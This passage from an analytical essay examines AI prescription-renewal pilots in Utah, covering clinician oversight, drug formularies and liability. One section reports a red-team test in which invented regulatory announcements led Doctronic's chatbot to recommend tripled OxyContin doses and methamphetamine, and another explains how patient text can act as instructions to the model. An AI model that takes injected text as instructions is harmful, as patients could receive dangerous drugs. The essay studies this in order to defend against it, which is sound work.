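Sampling works better for detecting that the system has a fault. Suppose a flaw affects only people on a drug combination found in one in 2,000 patients, and the system makes that mistake five times a day. The sample has a 41% chance of including at least one of those cases on the first day and about a 97% chance within a week. By then, 35 patients have received the wrong renewal, which is far better than finding the flaw after 5,000 have. But the reviewer has to recognise the error, and someone then has to notice the pattern.

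### Price on clinicians in the loop

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that the reviewer will recognise it. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), he argues that regulators rely too much on whichever clinician is present to govern medical AI. The FDA, for instance, expects some software to show clinicians the basis for a recommendation so that they can judge it themselves.

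The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* reports that Price thinks most clinicians lack the knowledge to oversee medical AI well. One algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays did well at the hospital that developed it but failed elsewhere because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A doctor looking at one X-ray cannot detect this problem. Clinicians are also short of time and prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine that is usually right. Medical schools can eventually close the knowledge gap, but better teaching does not give clinicians more time.

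Price also objects that requiring supervision limits access. In an interview with Michigan Law, he describes a tool that does part of an ophthalmologist's job but needs an ophthalmologist to check its answers, so it doesn't help a town without one. Utah's pilots have the same problem as long as physicians have to read every renewal.

In the short term, he proposes telling clinicians exactly what their role is, whether that is checking an answer for accuracy or explaining it kindly to a patient. In the longer term, he wants regulators to test AI systems on the assumption that little or no clinician oversight will be available, and then have experts audit random samples after release.

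Doctors have made a similar complaint. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the tool's answer, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document why, and she could be sued if the tool turns out to be right. The developer has passed the responsibility for safety to her. Many doctors who faced that choice hundreds of times would probably go along with the tool.

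### Experiments on catching AI errors

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes several experiments that test these worries. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI each worked through six written cases with AI advice available. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. In one case the AI suggested the wrong nerve disease and cited a test result that the physicians had never been given. The physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those with accurate advice. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial doesn't show how much it helped, but it clearly wasn't enough to protect them from flawed advice.

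Jabbour and colleagues found an effect of about the same size in 2023. They gave 457 American clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. Seeing predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the model had used did little to help.

The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have physicians answer before they see the AI's opinion. In a trial with 70 American physicians, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. In another experiment, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI model became gradually less reliable, and recording their own judgement first didn't improve their overall accuracy.

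The order of answers affects the AI as well. In an exploratory analysis of 58 exchanges from the 70-physician trial, an AI system that had seen the physician's three diagnoses repeated all three in 48% of cases. When the AI answered first, all three diagnoses matched in only 3%. If either party sees the other's answer first, the agreement rate partly measures deference. Blind review may not make the physician more accurate, but it keeps that deference out of the agreement rate.

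These experiments all involve diagnosis, and some contain far more errors than a reviewer would meet in practice. In Qazi's trial, the group that received flawed advice got it in three of its six cases. A physician reviewing prescription renewals might approve several hundred good ones before a dangerous one appears, and is probably less alert by then. I suspect real catch rates are worse than the experiments suggest, but they can be measured.

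A state could slip 100 renewals known to be bad into the review queue over a few months and count how many the physicians stop.

### The case against mandatory review

In August 2026 the medical journal *JAMA* published an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla arguing that physician review may make AI care worse. Emanuel is a bioethicist and former White House adviser. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their evidence and notes that Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI company, and that Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

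The argument begins with the claim that AI already matches or beats physicians at taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing some chronic diseases. The evidence closest to prescribing is a 2023 randomised trial in people with type 2 diabetes. Patients reached the right insulin dose in a median of 15 days when a voice-based AI system adjusted it, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

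Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where people were better than the AI, but adding a person worsened results where the AI was better. The essay suggests that this happens because experts tend to override algorithms, even when told the algorithm is more accurate, and because physicians lose skills they no longer practise. Emanuel and colleagues expect AI to be ready to work alone in some clinical tasks by 2030, but acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases.

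Whether the argument applies to renewals depends on how often the system is wrong and what a mistaken override costs. Suppose physicians catch half of the wrong renewals and needlessly hold 2% of the right ones. For every 1,000 renewals:

| | AI wrong in 10 | AI wrong in 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong renewals stopped | 5 | 0.5 |
| Right renewals held up | about 20 | about 20 |
| Review does more good than harm if a wrong renewal is worse than a delay by a factor of | 4 | 40 |
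| Physician cost per wrong renewal stopped | $1,500 | $15,000 |

Holding a lisinopril renewal for a day so a physician can review it does little harm to a patient with a week of pills left, while renewing the drug for a patient whose potassium is dangerously high could be fatal. If one renewal in 100 is wrong, reviewing all of them is clearly worthwhile. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the value of full review depends on the drug, and a state might do better to spend the money on following up patients. Emanuel and colleagues are right that review can stop being worthwhile as systems improve, but a state needs to know the error rate to tell whether that has happened.

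### The physicians' reply

In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, said that physicians have to be in the loop and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. That is a fair point about what patients want, but it doesn't address the claim about results. Most physicians seem to agree with him. In a survey by Sermo, a physicians' network, 99% said physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and none said AI should manage routine decisions without oversight (EMARKETER, *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*).

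Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, agrees in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026) that AI often does better than doctors when given a tidy set of facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But he doubts that patients can reliably supply those facts, because they often don't know which details matter. He cites an Oxford study in which AI did much worse when lay people described the case than when it received a written summary.

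Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply, in the same post, that the participants were describing someone else's illness. One participant described the worst headache of a patient's life as a bad headache, which a real patient would not do. Emanuel and Baker-Butler prefer a study of 461 real online visits, in which the AI questioned patients itself and judges rated its treatment recommendations above those of physicians who had access to the AI's recommendations.

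That study is better evidence, but it supports a narrower claim. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* criticises what appears to be the same study for covering simple complaints, mostly respiratory and urinary, and for letting the judges know which recommendations came from the AI. The AI also declined to make a recommendation in 21% of cases, so its good results come only from the cases where it did make one, with a physician available for the rest. Doctronic's system, which escalated 28% of requests, works similarly.

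Wachter's worry is serious for renewals because Doctronic's reviewers see only the file the AI has gathered. More review of that kind wouldn't help, but getting the laboratory results would.

Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accept that AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but argue that a human clinician must still be accountable for treatment decisions. They say AI cannot weigh a patient's circumstances, accept risk or take responsibility for the outcome, however accurate it becomes (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026).

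The medical profession is uneasy about being responsible for decisions that AI influences. According to a report by the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe), physicians remain responsible for these decisions even though they can't always see how the systems fail. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA called for laws to shield physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. This request is hard to reconcile with insisting on the final say over a decision, but it is reasonable when the doctor had no real chance of spotting the error.

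Accountability doesn't require anyone to read every case, however. The physicians who wrote the Kentucky nurses' manual were accountable for its instructions without seeing the patients. Someone could be accountable for an AI system's renewals in the same way if they approved the rules, saw the audit results and could switch the system off.

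## Limits on which drugs may be prescribed

A limit on which drugs someone may prescribe can prevent harm even when a supervising physician fails to notice a mistake. If an optometrist sends a pharmacy an order for insulin, the pharmacist refuses it without having to judge whether the patient needs the drug. States have set such limits for most of the new prescribing professions, and Utah has set them for every AI system it allows to renew or start a drug.

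### Limits by drug and limits by patient

A formulary can list either the drugs a prescriber may order or the drugs she may not. The choice matters most for drugs that nobody has considered yet, such as one the FDA has just approved. A list of permitted drugs excludes the new drug until someone adds it, while a list of forbidden drugs allows it immediately. The permitted list is safer, but someone has to keep it current, and patients wait for new drugs in the meantime.

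States can also limit prescribing by the patient's condition, again by naming what they allow or what they forbid.

| | Names what is allowed | Names what is forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Florida pharmacists' formulary; Doctronic's list | Ohio's current list for nurse prescribers; Legion Health's ban on antipsychotics and benzodiazepines |
| Patient's condition | Minor illnesses, for Idaho pharmacists; mild or moderate acne, for Nolla Health | Pregnancy, for Legion Health and Nolla Health |

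A limit on which drugs may be prescribed is easy to enforce because the drug's name is on the prescription. A pharmacist can see that an order is for tretinoin but not that the patient is eight weeks pregnant, so a limit based on the patient's condition works only if someone finds out about the condition.

### Florida's pharmacist formulary

A 1985 Florida law let pharmacists prescribe from a short list of drugs without a physician's agreement. The authority took effect in May 1987, according to *Current Status of Prescribing Pharmacists in Florida*, a 1989 survey.

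Under the statute, reproduced in the Florida Senate's *Pharmacist’s order for medicinal drugs; dispensing procedure; development of formulary* (2024), a committee chooses the drugs that pharmacists may order. It has three physicians, three pharmacists and a seventh member whom the committee selects. The committee may pick only from a few categories, including antihistamines and decongestants, fluoride, a treatment for lice, creams against infection, and drugs whose ingredients the FDA already allows in nonprescription products. It may not list a drug that the public can already buy without a prescription.

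Ibuprofen shows how little this allowed. GAO's *Nonprescription Drugs* (1995) notes that the 400 mg tablet needed a prescription, while shops sold tablets of up to 200 mg without one. Of the two, only the 400 mg tablet could qualify for the formulary, but a customer could get the same dose by taking two 200 mg tablets bought off the shelf. The FDA also moved 55 drug products from prescription to general sale between 1976 and July 1995. Any of those on Florida's formulary would have come off it.

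GAO found that Florida's pharmacists rarely used their authority and seldom kept the required records when they did. The law probably gave them too little reason to prescribe. A pharmacist who prescribed had to choose and dispense the drug personally, write up a prescription record and add a special label, none of which was required to recommend an over-the-counter product. The patient normally couldn't get a refill, and insurers had to pay only if their contracts provided for it. Pharmacists also disagreed about the law. *Pharmacists' Perceptions And Prescribing Activities Under The Florida Self-Care Consulting Law* sorted 490 of them into advocates and opponents.

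The most useful evidence comes from Eng, Bulfer and colleagues (1991), in *Assessment of the Florida Pharmacist Self-care Consultant Law*. About 18 months after the law took effect, they sent trained shoppers to 21 pharmacies to ask for help with a medical complaint. The pharmacists were courteous and followed the rules on labels and quantities. But they spent very little time assessing the complaint and did very poorly at finding out about the shopper's general health and other medicines.

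The pharmacists respected the limits on the drug but largely skipped the questions about the patient. The sample is small and old, but the pattern is plausible, because an inspector can later check a label or a quantity but not whether the pharmacist asked a question. The pharmacists did take more trouble when they prescribed than when they recommended a shelf product, so the authority may have improved their care a little.

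### Nurse prescribers in Ohio, and optometrists

Ohio has used both kinds of drug list for its nurse prescribers. At first, a committee of nurses, physicians and pharmacists kept a formulary of drugs that nurses could order, and it had to approve a new drug before nurses could use it. The state later replaced the formulary with an exclusion list, so nurses can now order any drug within their scope of practice, including a new one, unless it is on the list.

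That change makes sense for a generalist. A nurse practitioner in primary care may need to prescribe hundreds of drugs, so a list of exceptions is shorter and goes out of date more slowly. A list of permitted drugs is shorter for a pharmacist who treats a handful of minor complaints, and an AI system that only renews common medicines is closer to that case.

Legislatures generally let optometrists use drugs for examining the eye before drugs for treating it, as Rhode Island and West Virginia did in the 1970s. Many then allowed treatments for infections and allergies first, and added glaucoma drugs and some tablets later. This order roughly follows the risk. A drop that widens the pupil acts while the patient is still in the clinic and wears off within hours, whereas a steroid drop used at home can raise the pressure in the eye over several weeks while nobody is monitoring it. Utah has taken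 a similar approach with AI, allowing unchanged prescription renewals before new treatments.

### Idaho's conditions

Idaho limits its pharmacists mainly by the patient's situation. Colorado copied the model in 2021, and Singer and Joffe, writing in the Miami Herald for the Cato Institute, summarise it. A pharmacist may prescribe if at least one of four conditions holds:

- The patient does not need a new diagnosis. Someone with a known severe allergy whose adrenaline injector has expired would qualify.
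- The illness is minor and usually clears up by itself, as a cold sore does.
- A simple test, one that federal law exempts from most laboratory rules, can guide the decision. A throat swab for strep is an example.
- The patient would be in danger without the drug right away.

This approach avoids Florida's problem, because the pharmacist can choose the drug that suits the patient and the list does not go out of date. But it depends much more on the pharmacist's judgement. To know that a cough is minor, she has to rule out pneumonia, and doing so is itself a diagnosis. The "no new diagnosis" condition also relies on the existing diagnosis still being right.

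The test is the most reliable of the four conditions because its result does not depend on how well the patient describes the problem or how carefully the pharmacist listens. Utah's renewal pilots rely on the first condition but have no equivalent of the third, since the AI system can renew a drug without first confirming that any measurement is normal.

### Opioids and independent prescribing

States restrict controlled substances more often than any other category of drug, mainly because of opioids. Lozada and colleagues (2020), in *Opioid Prescribing by Primary Care Providers*, looked for overprescribing in claims from Medicare's drug programme. Most nurse practitioners and physician assistants prescribed opioids much as physicians did, but a larger share of them than of physicians were heavy prescribers, judged by how many patients received opioids, at what dose and for how long. Heavy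 prescribers in these two professions were far more common in states that let them prescribe independently.

The studies of independence described earlier mostly found little or no overall harm, although opioid prescriptions rose in Alexander and Schnell's. These results can be reconciled with those of Lozada and colleagues, who counted extreme prescribers, while the other studies mostly measured totals or averages. Suppose 95 nurses give opioids to 5% of their patients and five give them to 60%. The average is 7.75%. If all 100 nurses gave opioids to 8% of their patients, the average would be higher, but there would be no extreme prescribers. The first group would look slightly better in a study of averages, even though five of its nurses may be doing serious damage.

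Lozada and colleagues also compared different states at the same time, whereas Alexander and Schnell followed states as their laws changed. Where the law stops nurse practitioners from ordering strong opioids, few of them can become heavy prescribers. Some of the gap between states therefore reflects the restriction itself, and patients in the restricted states may simply get their opioids from a physician. Claims records also don't show whether patients needed the drugs. A physician assistant in a pain clinic could look like an overprescriber if the data listed him under primary care.

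Independence probably has a small effect on the typical prescriber, but it gives a few bad ones more freedom to overprescribe. A state can find those few by searching its prescription records, which is more precise than banning opioids for the whole profession. Searching for outliers is less useful with an AI system because all its copies share the same faults, which is a good reason to keep opioids off its list of permitted drugs for longer than off a nurse's.

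### Utah's drug lists

Each prescribing pilot in Utah has its own list of permitted drugs, ranging from roughly 20 to 200 drugs, according to the FAQ of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. None of the lists includes a controlled substance. The office is less willing to test AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, but it does not permanently rule anything out.

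Doctronic's signed agreement limits the system to renewing drugs on a schedule of 192. Some of these, such as vitamin E and melatonin, are available to anyone without a prescription, so the system's reach is smaller than the total suggests. The schedule gives one or two diagnoses for each drug, but no strengths or maximum doses. The dose comes from the patient's existing prescription.

The office has since removed butalbital and flecainide, leaving the 190 drugs advertised in Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*. The FAQ gives no reasons, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that safety concerns led the state to remove drugs, including one for irregular heartbeats, presumably flecainide.

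Butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, is a Schedule III drug by itself, but the federal government exempts some headache tablets that combine it with acetaminophen. A rule against controlled substances may therefore not cover the combination on Doctronic's list, so somebody needs to check such a list drug by drug.

Flecainide steadies the heartbeat in some patients but can cause a fatal rhythm in people who have had a heart attack. Although the danger depends on the patient, the state responded by removing the drug. This rule is simple and hard to get around, but patients who take flecainide safely have also lost the service.

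The blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban are still on the published schedule. A critic interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer points out that they become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer or another cause of internal bleeding, and he often finds after six months that a patient's situation has changed. The argument for keeping them is that a patient who runs out may have a stroke.

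### Why a limit in separate software holds

A language model receives both its instructions and the patient's messages as text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a patient can write something that the model treats as an instruction. Adding instructions to ignore such messages will help, but these are also text, and a determined person may find a way around them.

A drug list enforced by ordinary software, by contrast, doesn't depend on the chatbot's judgment. Suppose a patient persuades the chatbot that Utah now allows renewals of oxycodone, and the chatbot tries to send one. A separate program checks the drug's name in the order against the 190 on the list and rejects the order because oxycodone isn't there. The program never reads the conversation, so nothing the patient writes can change the result. The same check stops the order if the chatbot has simply made a mistake.

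This protection depends on how the company builds the system:

- Every order must pass through the check, with no other route to the pharmacy.
- The chatbot must not be able to edit the list.
- The program must reject anything it does not recognise, including misspelled names.
- The dose and the proof of an earlier prescription must come from a record that the patient can't alter.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. Doctronic's software reads the drug and dose from the patient's photograph of the label, and people can forge labels. The company then checks Surescripts, the prescription network. The signed agreement requires the company to send the case to a clinician if the network shows a newer prescription, but it does not specify what happens if the network has no record of the drug. Refusing requests for drugs with no record would close the gap.

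The office now requires any future proposal for a pilot that starts treatments to have "deterministic, rules-based guardrails", meaning fixed rules that give the same answer every time. Doctronic also has a second AI system, which it calls a guardian, that monitors conversations for risky behaviour. This helps detect emergencies, but the tricks that fool the first model may also fool the second.

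### The attack on Doctronic's chatbot

In January 2026, soon after the pilot began, the London security firm Mindgard tested Doctronic's public chatbot by trying to make it misbehave. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) reported in March that the testers got the chatbot to accept invented regulatory announcements as real. It then repeated false claims about vaccines, tripled the usual dose of the opioid OxyContin and recommended methamphetamine as a treatment. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said it was among the easiest targets he had ever broken.

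Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic on 23 January and received an automated message two days later saying the company had resolved the issue. It wrote again on 27 January to say the flaws remained, and Doctronic closed that ticket as well. Doctronic told Axios that it welcomes such research and tests its own systems continually. Mindgard sells security testing, so it benefits from alarming results, but Doctronic does not dispute that the chatbot produced the text.

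Doctronic says Mindgard attacked the wrong system. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* (2026), Pavelle said that the Utah version gets the list of drugs from the patient's records, checks doses against outside databases and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. He said a researcher might get the chatbot to promise an opioid, but the chatbot can't change the code that controls prescriptions. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

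The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it had known about this kind of weakness before the pilot and had designed the safeguards with it in mind. In its later update, it concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely and that hard stops would prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances.

The state and the company have the better argument about OxyContin, provided the software works as Pavelle describes. The test is weaker evidence about renewals of permitted drugs. Axios notes that a malicious user could influence refill recommendations or medical summaries within a session. In phase one, a physician who reads a false summary might approve a renewal they would otherwise have questioned. "Typical users" is also a narrow standard, because red-teaming is meant to find out what atypical users can do.

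The state's wider defence of the pilot relies on those physicians too. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend it. Officials refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. From phase two onwards, the software's own limits will have to stop a bad order before it reaches the pharmacy. Before then, the state could pay a firm like Mindgard to attack the Utah version and try to get a drug that isn't on the list.

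### What a list cannot catch

Pavelle doubted that there was much of a black market for statins, which lower cholesterol, and he is probably right that few people will trick the system into renewing them. The more likely danger is that the system will renew a permitted drug for a patient who should no longer take it, which can happen without any deception.

Approving drugs one by one doesn't mean that anyone has approved their combinations, and a list of 190 drugs contains 17,955 possible pairs. Doctronic's schedule includes nitroglycerin, for chest pain, and sildenafil, for erectile dysfunction. Each is reasonable to renew on its own, but together they can cause a dangerous drop in blood pressure, and doctors tell patients never to combine them. Pavelle says that the system checks each renewal against a commercial database of drug interactions, which would catch the pair if the system had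 a record of both drugs. But it would renew nitroglycerin for a man who bought sildenafil from a website and was too embarrassed to mention it.

A list of permitted drugs also doesn't show when a patient's dose needs to change. Some patients on apixaban need a lower dose as they age and their kidneys weaken. Doctronic's system would have to recognise that something had changed and escalate the case.

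Patients can easily defeat a limit by condition. Someone who has learned that reporting dizziness leads to a doctor's appointment can answer "no" next time. This requires no technical skill, and the patient may think of it as saving time. The separate software would let the order through because the drug is permitted and the dose is usual.

States could strengthen these limits by basing them on measurements instead of patients' answers. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a critic who points out that Doctronic's system can't take the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, while a pharmacist can. Utah could require the software to refuse such a renewal unless a pharmacy or clinic has sent it a reading directly, taken within the past three months. Some patients would have to make an extra trip, but many pharmacies have a blood-pressure machine near the counter where patients would collect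 their tablets anyway.

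## Liability, discipline and the pharmacist's check

A drug list blocks only the dangers its writers foresaw. For other dangers, American law holds each prescriber personally responsible for her decisions and lets a pharmacist refuse any order. Neither check depends on a supervisor, so both still apply to a nurse practitioner in Idaho who has no agreement with a physician.

### One dangerous prescription

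A nurse practitioner at a walk-in clinic prescribes oxycodone, a strong opioid, for a patient's injured back. The patient already takes alprazolam, prescribed for anxiety by a psychiatrist across town, but doesn't mention it. Both drugs slow breathing, and together they can stop it.

The first checks are on the prescriber, who needs a current state licence that covers Schedule II drugs and a federal registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration. The pharmacy can reject the order if either has lapsed. These checks stop people who have lost the right to prescribe, but she is entitled to write this order, so it passes.

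The next check is the state's prescription-monitoring database, which records the controlled substances that pharmacies have dispensed to each patient. Every state now runs one, and most require prescribers to consult it in at least some cases before ordering an opioid. If she searches it, she will see the alprazolam and can choose another painkiller, but if she skips the search, the order goes through.

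The pharmacist then screens the prescription for interactions, duplicate drugs, wrong doses, allergies and conflicts with the patient's illnesses. A 1990 federal law requires this for patients on Medicaid, and most states have extended the duty to everyone. If the patient gets both drugs from the same pharmacy chain, its software should flag the pair. Otherwise the pharmacist has to find the alprazolam in the state database. She can then phone the clinic, and refuse to dispense if the answer doesn't satisfy her. For controlled substances, federal rules also give her a "corresponding responsibility", so she can face penalties for knowingly filling an order that has no legitimate medical purpose.

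Once the patient has taken both drugs, the remaining checks can no longer protect him. If he is injured, he can sue the nurse practitioner for malpractice. He must prove that she owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a competent prescriber, and injured him as a result. If her insurer pays, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal registry that also records discipline by licensing boards. Hospitals must check the registry before letting a clinician practise there, and every two years afterwards. Her licensing board can restrict, suspend or revoke her licence, and the Drug Enforcement Administration can act against her registration.

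Licence cases can be slow, even when the penalty is severe. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2023) describes an advanced practice nurse who co-founded a clinic. In December 2021 a patient complained of paying a large fee for ineffective treatment of nerve damage, and investigators found other complainants. The nurse surrendered the licence in 2023, more than a year after the first complaint, neither admitting nor denying the findings.

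### How often pharmacists catch errors

In a 1992 study of community pharmacies in five states, Rupp and colleagues found that pharmacists stepped in to fix a problem with about 2% of new prescriptions. Reviewers judged that just over a quarter of those problems, or roughly one for every 200 new prescriptions, could have harmed the patient.

To measure how many errors pharmacists miss, somebody has to send in prescriptions already known to be dangerous, because counting the errors they catch doesn't show this. In 2016, Chicago Tribune testers took prescriptions for pairs of drugs that are hazardous together to 255 pharmacies, and about half dispensed both drugs without a warning. The test covered one region and only a few drug pairs, so it doesn't give a national miss rate. But it does show that a pharmacist's review is an unreliable last defence, even against the kind of error that pharmacy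 software is designed to detect.

Both findings concern prescriptions that were new to the pharmacy. I expect pharmacists to catch fewer problems with renewals, because the order looks the same as the one they filled last time. Any change is usually in the patient's health, which doesn't appear on the prescription.

### What independence did to physicians' liability

A patient harmed by a nurse practitioner can often sue the supervising physician too, either for poor supervision or because the law treats the nurse practitioner as acting for the physician. *The Extraregulatory Effect of Nurse Practitioner Scope-of-Practice Laws on Physician Malpractice Rates* (McMichael, Safriet and Buerhaus, 2018) found that physicians made fewer malpractice payments in cases involving nurse practitioners when states loosened their scope-of-practice rules.

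A fall in physicians' malpractice payments doesn't show that patients suffered fewer injuries. If a state removes the supervisor from the legal relationship, patients have one fewer person to sue, and some of the cost may move to the nurse practitioner and her insurer. Payments would also fall if physicians had been supervising carelessly and no longer supervised at all.

The result suggests that supervision laws make physicians pay for some mistakes they would otherwise have had nothing to do with, which helps explain the fees for collaborative agreements. A physician who charges $10,000 a year may spend little time reading charts, but he accepts a share of the risk from someone else's prescribing. For patients, the arrangement works partly as extra insurance. It may also prevent injuries, but only if the threat of a lawsuit makes him read the charts more carefully.

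### Who answers for an AI renewal

The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy state that every AI-issued refill carries the name and licence of a physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol set for the AI system. Companies must meet the insurance requirement described earlier and give pharmacists a direct line to a licensed professional on the company's staff. As written, these rules preserve several of the checks on a human prescriber.

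| Check | Nurse practitioner | AI renewal service in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Board can suspend or revoke it | None; the state can end the agreement |
| Federal registration | Needed for controlled substances | No role, because the lists exclude those drugs |
| Monitoring database | Shows patients' controlled substances | Little role, for the same reason |
| Malpractice claim | Against her, and sometimes her supervisor | Against the company, and possibly the named physician |
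| National Practitioner Data Bank | Payments follow her to her next job | Records a payment only if it is for a named practitioner |
| Pharmacist | Can refuse, or phone her | Can refuse, or phone the company |

The signed agreements don't match the FAQ on every point. Doctronic's October 2025 agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has no insurance clause, although the company says it holds a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). The agreement also suspends the state rule that telehealth providers must keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Instead, Doctronic promises to log every step of the system's decisions. An injured patient's lawyer would need that log, so the state should require the company to keep it at least until the patient's deadline to sue has passed.

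Doctronic's terms of service were worse for patients. Besides the malpractice waiver that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed deleting in May, the terms included a statement that the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship and a cap on damages of $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office also proposed removing those two terms for AI renewals. Slides from the State of Utah list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot but don't include the new wording. Nolla Health, whose contract bans such disclaimers, must also submit its terms to the office for review before launch.

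The agreements leave patients free to sue, but they can't settle whom a court would hold liable. Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, told Marketplace it was unclear whether the company would bear the responsibility that a signing doctor normally has. Courts haven't decided, she said, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". Some proposals would shift liability to developers as systems become more autonomous. Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) reports that many states introduced bills on harm from AI tools, but none had passed by mid-year.

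### A dangerous renewal

In a less dramatic AI version of the oxycodone case, a man takes apixaban, a blood thinner on Doctronic's list, and has started taking ibuprofen every day for a sore knee. The combination can cause serious bleeding, but no pharmacy has a record of the ibuprofen because he bought it at a supermarket.

The monitoring database covers neither apixaban nor ibuprofen. Doctronic's system asks the patient what else he takes, but he thinks of ibuprofen as something from the supermarket and leaves it out. The pharmacist sees a familiar drug at the usual dose. The doctor who first prescribed apixaban might know about the knee, but Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that Doctronic doesn't alert the original prescriber and leaves that to the patient. The doctor would see the renewal in Surescripts, the prescription network, only if they happened to look.

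The office's May memorandum proposed better protection for this patient. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the system would ask about specific signs of bleeding, recent or planned surgery, and newly started painkillers such as ibuprofen. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days. At about day 90, a physician would check his kidney function and whether he still needed the drug, then review the case twice a year. A man who would forget to list ibuprofen may well remember it when asked directly. If Doctronic follows these rules in full, he would get closer attention than many clinics give, through the design of the service, without anyone needing to fear a lawsuit.

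Pharmacists must still check prescriptions that an AI system renews, but they can't be sure what that duty now involves. *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, asks how corresponding responsibility applies when an AI system decides to renew. That federal duty covers only controlled substances, which Utah's systems may not renew, so in practice the question is about the ordinary state-law duty to screen each order. The newsletter also asks whether a pharmacy in another state may treat such a renewal as valid. Because of that doubt alone, a pharmacist there could refuse to supply a Utah patient who runs out of tablets on holiday, however safe the drug.

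The direct line helps only if the person who answers knows something the pharmacist doesn't. A nurse practitioner who gets the call about oxycodone has examined the patient, but Doctronic's physician may never have seen the case and can consult only the file the AI system collected. The physician can still stop the renewal or contact the patient, which is often enough.

### A name on decisions nobody read

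In the final phase of Doctronic's pilot, physicians will review 5–10% of renewals. If the service handled 10,000 renewals a day and physicians reviewed a tenth of them, about 9,000 a day, or roughly 3.3 million a year, would go out in the name of physicians who had not read them. If one in 10,000 of those were seriously wrong, the named physicians would have to answer for about 330 serious errors a year in decisions they had not made.

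In the Done Global case, signing refills without reading them contributed to a clinician's criminal conviction. Utah has in effect agreed to an outwardly similar arrangement, but the drugs are safer, the AI system asks questions each time, and the state knows about the arrangement.

Utah addresses this with the exemption from discipline described earlier, which protects Doctronic's named physician only if he doesn't interact directly with the patient or another clinician. The FAQ's statement that the licensing standards for responsible professionals are "untouched" is hard to reconcile with this exemption.

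The protection is fair, since nobody should lose a licence over a decision they had no chance to make. But it also removes most of the value of a physician's signature. Physicians who sign an ordinary prescription can lose their careers over it, so they have a reason to check it. Here the signature mainly supplies the name and number that pharmacies need to process the order.

The condition on the protection also discourages physicians from stepping in. A physician who phones a worried patient or answers a pharmacist's question appears to lose the exemption and come back under the ordinary rules. This has some logic, because he is then making a decision of his own. But the state could remove the disincentive by extending the exemption to anyone who steps in to check or stop a renewal.

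A patient can still sue the named physician, whatever the division has promised. A physician who supervises a nurse practitioner is in a similar position, but he has usually met her and can read any of her charts. It would make more sense to hold the AI system's physician liable for what he controls, such as the protocol he approved, the audits he did and any warnings he ignored, and to hold the company liable for each renewal. Utah's requirement of insurance or self-insurance supports this approach, though it doesn't bind a court.

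### Money in place of a licence

A nurse practitioner's malpractice insurer pays for her mistakes, so she faces less financial risk than it seems, but she can't insure against losing her licence. Losing it ends the career she trained for, and the National Practitioner Data Bank makes it hard to start again in another state.

A company has nothing equivalent to lose. It can lose money and access to a market, but its founders can start another company. The data bank collects malpractice reports on individual practitioners, so if a company settles a claim without any payment on a physician's behalf, the settlement may not appear there. The next state to consider the product would then have to learn of it some other way.

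Damages can still change a company's behaviour if enough injured patients claim. Suppose a service renews a million prescriptions a year and causes 20 serious injuries, each worth $500,000 in damages. An extra check costs $2 a renewal and would prevent half of the injuries.

| Share of injured patients who claim | Damages avoided | Cost of the check | Worth it to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
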